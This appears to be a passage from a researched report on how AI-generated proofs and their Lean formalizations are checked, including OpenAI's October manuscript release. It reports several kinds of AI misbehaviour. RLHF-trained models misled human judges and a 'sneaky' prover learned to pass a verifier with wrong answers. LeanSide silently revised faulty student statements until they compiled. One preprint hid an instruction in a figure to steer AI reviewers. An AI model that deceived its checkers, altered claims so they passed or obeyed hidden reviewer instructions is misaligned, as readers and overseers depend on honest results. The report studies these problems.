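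Some departures from the written proof are improvements. Axiom Math said it had found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers while formalizing the classification of finite simple groups. In those places, Lean must have checked a corrected argument instead of the printed one. Such a correction is useful if the system reports it, because the authors can then repair the paper.

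Bastounis and colleagues worry most about shared libraries such as Mathlib, where one mistranslated statement could affect everything built on it. Those results would still be proved, but they would not mean what readers thought.

### Checking the argument a student wrote

LeanSide (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026), a system for undergraduate mathematics, tries to check the user's own argument instead of finding any valid proof. It splits a student's proof into small claims and turns each into a Lean statement before trying to prove any of them. A model given only the Lean code and Lean's error messages then translates each statement back into prose, so the student can compare it with what they meant.

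The team tested LeanSide in a linear algebra course, where students submitted 137 proofs in 23 study sessions. Experts judged 56 proofs fully correct, 57 wrong in at least one step, and 24 correct but incomplete. LeanSide rarely passed a flawed proof, but it marked 11 of the 56 correct proofs as containing an error and another four as incomplete, so it wrongly rejected about 27% of them.

Some of these students had used an unusual approach, and the model that LeanSide used to keep response times short could not prove their steps. Others had left out something a human reader would assume, such as that the letters in P = UΣV stood for matrices. LeanSide wrongly rejected only about 4% of the correct steps that it had translated faithfully, but the proofs averaged more than eight steps each, so a correct proof had many chances to be wrongly rejected.

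Guo and colleagues also counted the mistranslations:

| Steps, as judged by experts | Total | Translated unfaithfully |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,038 | 18 (2%) |
| Incorrect | 117 | 22 (19%) |

Mistranslation was thus about eleven times as common when the student had made a mistake. In 12 cases, LeanSide silently corrected a small slip, such as a missing transpose that made it impossible to multiply two matrices. It was told to preserve mistakes, but the faulty statement would not compile, so it kept revising the statement until it compiled.

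Students noticed 83% of the steps that the experts had judged unfaithful, and in 11 revisions they discovered their own mistake because the translation differed from what they had written. In three cases they missed the change, usually because the system had proved the altered claim and put a green mark beside it. One student learned from the comments in the Lean code that a verified step was true only because both sides equaled 0, which was not the student's reason.

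Students who had doubted their work gained little confidence at first from a green mark on the whole proof. They became more confident as they confirmed that each translated step matched what they had meant. Guo and colleagues expect stronger models to reject fewer correct proofs, but think these models may reduce unfaithful translations only slightly.

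## How human readers are misled and how they check

Like readers who see LeanSide's green marks, readers of ordinary prose proofs rely on signs other than the argument itself. Few people check every line of a paper. Instead, readers judge much of it by its confident tone, familiar structure and citations, and by the routine steps they can verify quickly.

### Signs of a careful author

These signs are useful when a person wrote the proof. Someone who can set up the notation, cite the right theorems and get the routine steps right has usually studied the subject enough to notice when the hard step fails. Writing a paper also takes weeks, and a public mistake can harm the author's reputation.

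*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history of how mathematicians accept proofs, cites research showing that professional mathematicians also take much of their knowledge on trust, without anyone checking every step. Editors of leading journals judge a paper's importance first and have its correctness checked later. Trust can fail even when the author is excellent. Vladimir Voevodsky discovered years after publication that a key lemma in one of his papers was wrong. The error had survived because readers don't check a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail.

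A language model can produce all the usual signs of a sound proof in minutes, whether or not it has an argument for the hard step. Suppose half of human proofs and half of model proofs are valid. If 80% of valid human proofs look polished but only 10% of invalid ones do, a polished human proof is valid about 89% of the time. If a model polishes 95% of its proofs regardless of validity, a polished one is still valid only 50% of the time, so readers can't use polish to judge whether the proof is correct.

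Tao describes another sign that disappears when a model polishes a text. Human authors leave what he calls "natural friction" around the parts they found difficult, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a paragraph they have clearly rewritten several times, and this shows readers where to slow down. Without it, routine and difficult steps can look equally easy. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, likewise observes that problems in AI-assisted papers are harder to spot on the surface, but does not measure this.

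### The work of refereeing

First Proof's June test shows how much expert time it takes to check even short proofs. Abouzaid and colleagues brought referees to Harvard for two days. Each graded at most four solutions to a single problem, and no solution could exceed 12 pages. The editors assigned three referees to each solution that looked more intricate and two to each of the others. The referees were specialists and could ask each other questions, yet Abouzaid still named the difficulty of checking as a main finding.

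If each of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October needed two referee reports, and each referee wrote four, the job would take 361 specialists. Some of the manuscripts are far longer than 12 pages. Simpler mathematics also takes time to check. For *QEDBENCH*, experts spent more than 1,000 hours on 1,360 university-level proofs, or about 45 minutes per proof.

Volunteers can't keep up with the number of AI-generated proofs. According to Tao, the website that collects Erdős's problems already had dozens of these submissions by August. For many of them, no expert had offered to check the proof and vouch for it, and some of the people who submitted them had said they weren't qualified to check them.

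### Experiments on human judges

Training can make a model's work harder to judge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for responses that people rate highly. People had a few minutes to judge a model's answers to reading-comprehension questions or its programs for coding problems. After RLHF, the model was no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people accepted its wrong answers rose by about 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programs.

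OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* examined how well people could judge solutions to grade-school math problems. Training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors in judging them. The researchers also trained a small verifier to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a "helpful" model for correct solutions that the verifier accepted and a "sneaky" model for wrong solutions that it accepted. During training, people became more accurate at judging the helpful model's solutions and less accurate at judging the sneaky model's. Rewarding a model for convincing a checker can therefore make its mathematics easier to check or more deceptive, depending on whether the reward also requires the mathematics to be correct.

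Neither study asked mathematicians to judge proofs, and the models are long out of date. Evidence on mathematicians is still thin because most later studies treat experts' verdicts as correct and use them to measure models. Li and colleagues, for example, gave their experts the AI's error analysis along with each flagged proof of a proposition from Euclid, so the study doesn't show how many errors the experts would have found unaided. The LeanSide study comes closer, but it tested students checking translations of their own work.

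None of these studies measured how often mathematicians accept an invalid AI proof, or whether they do better with human proofs. A direct test would mix valid and invalid proofs by people and models, hide their origin and count the errors that readers missed.

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a checking tool called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, all of which claimed progress on a central problem. Outside experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions survived revision, so the internal reviewers had not approved false theorems.

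Reviewers can also report errors that don't exist. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of the ten results that OpenAI published in August. One assessment reported an error that arose because text extracted from a PDF was missing a bar over a symbol. Sienicki and Sienicki found no confirmed substantive error in a main result among the assessments, but they did not reconstruct the proofs themselves.

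### OpenAI's October release

OpenAI posted its 722 manuscripts on October 6. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three within 24 hours because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, not all of which had faulty proofs. The changes included proof repairs, clearer hypotheses and an updated citation. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch he expected people to find more errors.

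The three withdrawals make up 0.4% of the manuscripts, but this is a poor estimate of the error rate because hardly anyone had checked the rest. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs might contain errors.

The sign error also shows the risk of releasing papers that depend on one another. One of the most important manuscripts concerns Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can always determine whether a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that the 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release that nobody had confirmed at the time. A reader who checked all 62 pages would still not know whether the theorem was true. If each of the three papers independently had a 95% chance of being correct,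 the chance that all three were correct would be about 86%.

Sources agree on the main totals but describe them differently. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) refers to 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems, while other reports call them 372 problems. Counts of the formal proofs vary much more. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026), a critique of the release, reports 162 machine-verified papers. The table compares this count with others, using approximate numbers where the source gave only a percentage.

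| Source | What the source counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leech and colleagues, October | Results with a complete Lean proof | About 156 | 42% of 372 results |
| DeMillo and Lipton, November | Machine-verified papers | 162 | 22% of 722 manuscripts |
| Xena, November | Manuscripts with some Lean code | About 325 | 45% of 722 manuscripts |
| Xena, November | Results whose Lean code states the main theorem | About 252 | 68% of 372 results |

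DeMillo and Lipton's 162 is close to Leech and colleagues' 156, so it may really be a count of results, which would make it 44% of the total instead of 22%. Xena's figures are higher partly because they include incomplete formalizations. OpenAI also said it would add more formal proofs as it obtained them, so the later counts may include new ones.

When the results were released, fewer than half had a complete Lean proof. For those that did, someone still had to confirm that the code was sound and stated the right theorem. In November, the Xena blog noted that nobody had yet done this systematically, though its author had no reason to think the checks would fail.

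### The dispute over mass-produced proofs

DeMillo and Lipton consider the release "industrial pollution" of mathematics. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that proof is a social process, in which mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading it, criticizing it, generalizing it and using it. Models have made manuscripts very easy to produce, but mathematicians still have limited attention to give them. DeMillo and Lipton fear that a flood of unexamined papers will make it impossible to find the good ones.

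They don't think Lean solves this, partly because a Lean proof depends on its definitions. Euler's formula for polyhedra is V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. It holds for a cube, but a cube with a cubical hole sealed inside has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 4. Mathematicians took about a century to work out which solids the formula covers. A model that formalizes a new conjecture could likewise use a definition that doesn't capture the intended concept, so readers would have to check the definitions before relying on the proof.

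This is a good objection, and mismatches between papers and their Lean code show that the problem occurs in practice. But DeMillo and Lipton also predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems. The formal proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis contradict this.

They also object that readers must trust a long chain of software, including Lean's kernel, the compiler and the operating system. They count the model that wrote the proof as part of this chain, but readers don't have to trust it, because the kernel checks the finished proof however the model found it. Kernel bugs are a real risk, but checking the proof with independent kernels reduces it.

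They also argue that an unreadable proof is of little use even if Lean never makes a mistake, because Lean reports only whether the proof passes, and a student can't learn a new technique from that. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) goes further, concluding from the 1979 paper that readers are what make mathematics trustworthy, so a proof nobody can read isn't trustworthy at all.

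Some leading advocates of formalization share part of this concern. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large formal library but describe most of OpenAI's October write-ups as impenetrable. They also recall a sphere-packing project in which an AI company produced a formal proof. The original team found the code too much trouble to clean up, so they discarded it and wrote their own, still with help from AI. The paper argues that a formal proof of a theorem nobody doubted is valuable only if people can build on it.

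Supporters of formal checking answer that it frees readers for other work. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as a solution to a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can verify every result they use. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct. Readers develop a sense of which human papers are reliable, but they wouldn't know which of these 100 was wrong. If a theorem relied on 50 such papers, the chance that all 50 were correct would be only about 61%. The essay concludes that ten papers a year with formal proofs would be more useful.

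Fukui goes further and argues that once mathematicians have agreed on a formal statement, peer review is no longer needed to check the proof. His best example is the Kepler conjecture. After years of work, the referees reported that they were 99% certain of the proof but couldn't check all the computations. A formal proof later confirmed the result. Fukui doesn't claim that reviewers have become unnecessary. People still have to decide whether the formal statement is the right one and work out why the theorem is true. Fukui is a forensic psychiatrist, and his paper is unrefereed.

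In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), postdoctoral mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". By his standard, he doesn't know that OpenAI's theorems are true until he has studied the proofs and convinced himself. He sees a proof as a dialogue between someone who makes a claim and a skeptic who resists it. Lean automates the skeptic's role, but its certificate doesn't give the reader the understanding that comes from raising objections and having them answered.

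Friedman is right about this, but mathematicians also appeal to authority when they cite a published theorem without checking its proof. Lean has the advantage that anyone with a powerful enough computer can repeat the check. For someone who only needs to know whether a theorem is true, a well-vetted statement and checks by several kernels are better evidence than an ordinary referee's report. They don't help someone who wants to understand the proof or adapt its method to another problem.

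### Checks in order of cost

The easiest checks take minutes. Readers can compare the theorem with the original question to see whether the proof establishes something weaker. They can also check for a list of corrections, like the one OpenAI keeps for its October manuscripts, which can show that a result depends on a withdrawn paper. Many general claims, including the one about x + 4/x², can be shown to be false by trying a few values.

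A reader can cheaply ask fresh copies of a model to look for errors, which catches many faulty calculations and missing cases. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), human annotators examined proofs from six university subjects after a model had reviewed each proof eight times. They found substantive errors in 7.5% of the proofs that had passed all eight reviews and in 30.2% of those that had passed only seven, so even a single objection is worth investigating.

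Research papers can be harder for models to review. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture by Kamnitzer that passed three reviews by ChatGPT and Codex before OSVerify found an error that invalidated it. Authors can also manipulate model reviewers. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a preprint with an instruction to AI reviewers hidden in a figure, in tiny type that matched the color of the graph.

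Looking up the exact statements cited in a proof's decisive steps might take an hour, but it catches invented theorems and real ones that the proof overstates. Some cited papers don't exist. Retraction Watch reports an analysis in which about one in 277 biomedical papers from early 2026 cited a nonexistent paper, up from one in 2,828 in 2023.

Finding a missing hard step takes longer, since the writing may not show where it is. A reader can check where the proof uses each hypothesis. The bluff about x + 1/x never uses the fact that the product of the terms is constant, so it would apply equally to x + 4/x², where the conclusion is false. A reader can also write out any "standard arguments" at a decisive point, because they may not exist.

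If the proof comes with Lean code, someone who knows Lean can often check a short statement quickly, which catches a mistranslated or missing main theorem. For example, Leech and colleagues cite a 199-page paper on the zeta function from the October release, whose formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition. Compiling the code and listing its axioms then catches placeholders and unproved assumptions. Xena's author runs unfamiliar code in an isolated environment because the code could in theory delete his files.

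Questioning by specialists is more demanding because it takes up other people's time. Tao proposes that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with proper credit to earlier work. DeMillo and Lipton similarly challenge AI developers to choose one theorem, present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and take questions from the audience. Such a talk can expose a step that the authors don't understand, a poorly chosen definition or a missing attribution.

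Formalizing a whole paper usually takes more work than any other check, though AI has made it much easier. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how he formally verifies his own papers and gives instructions for any mathematician with a subscription to a frontier model. Fukui claimed to have proved that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A journal's reviewer declined to search the long manuscript for an error and suggested that he try Lean instead. Fukui had never used Lean, and he spent months formalizing the proof. At the last step, he had to state separately a claim that his manuscript had passed over, and he realized that he had never proved it.
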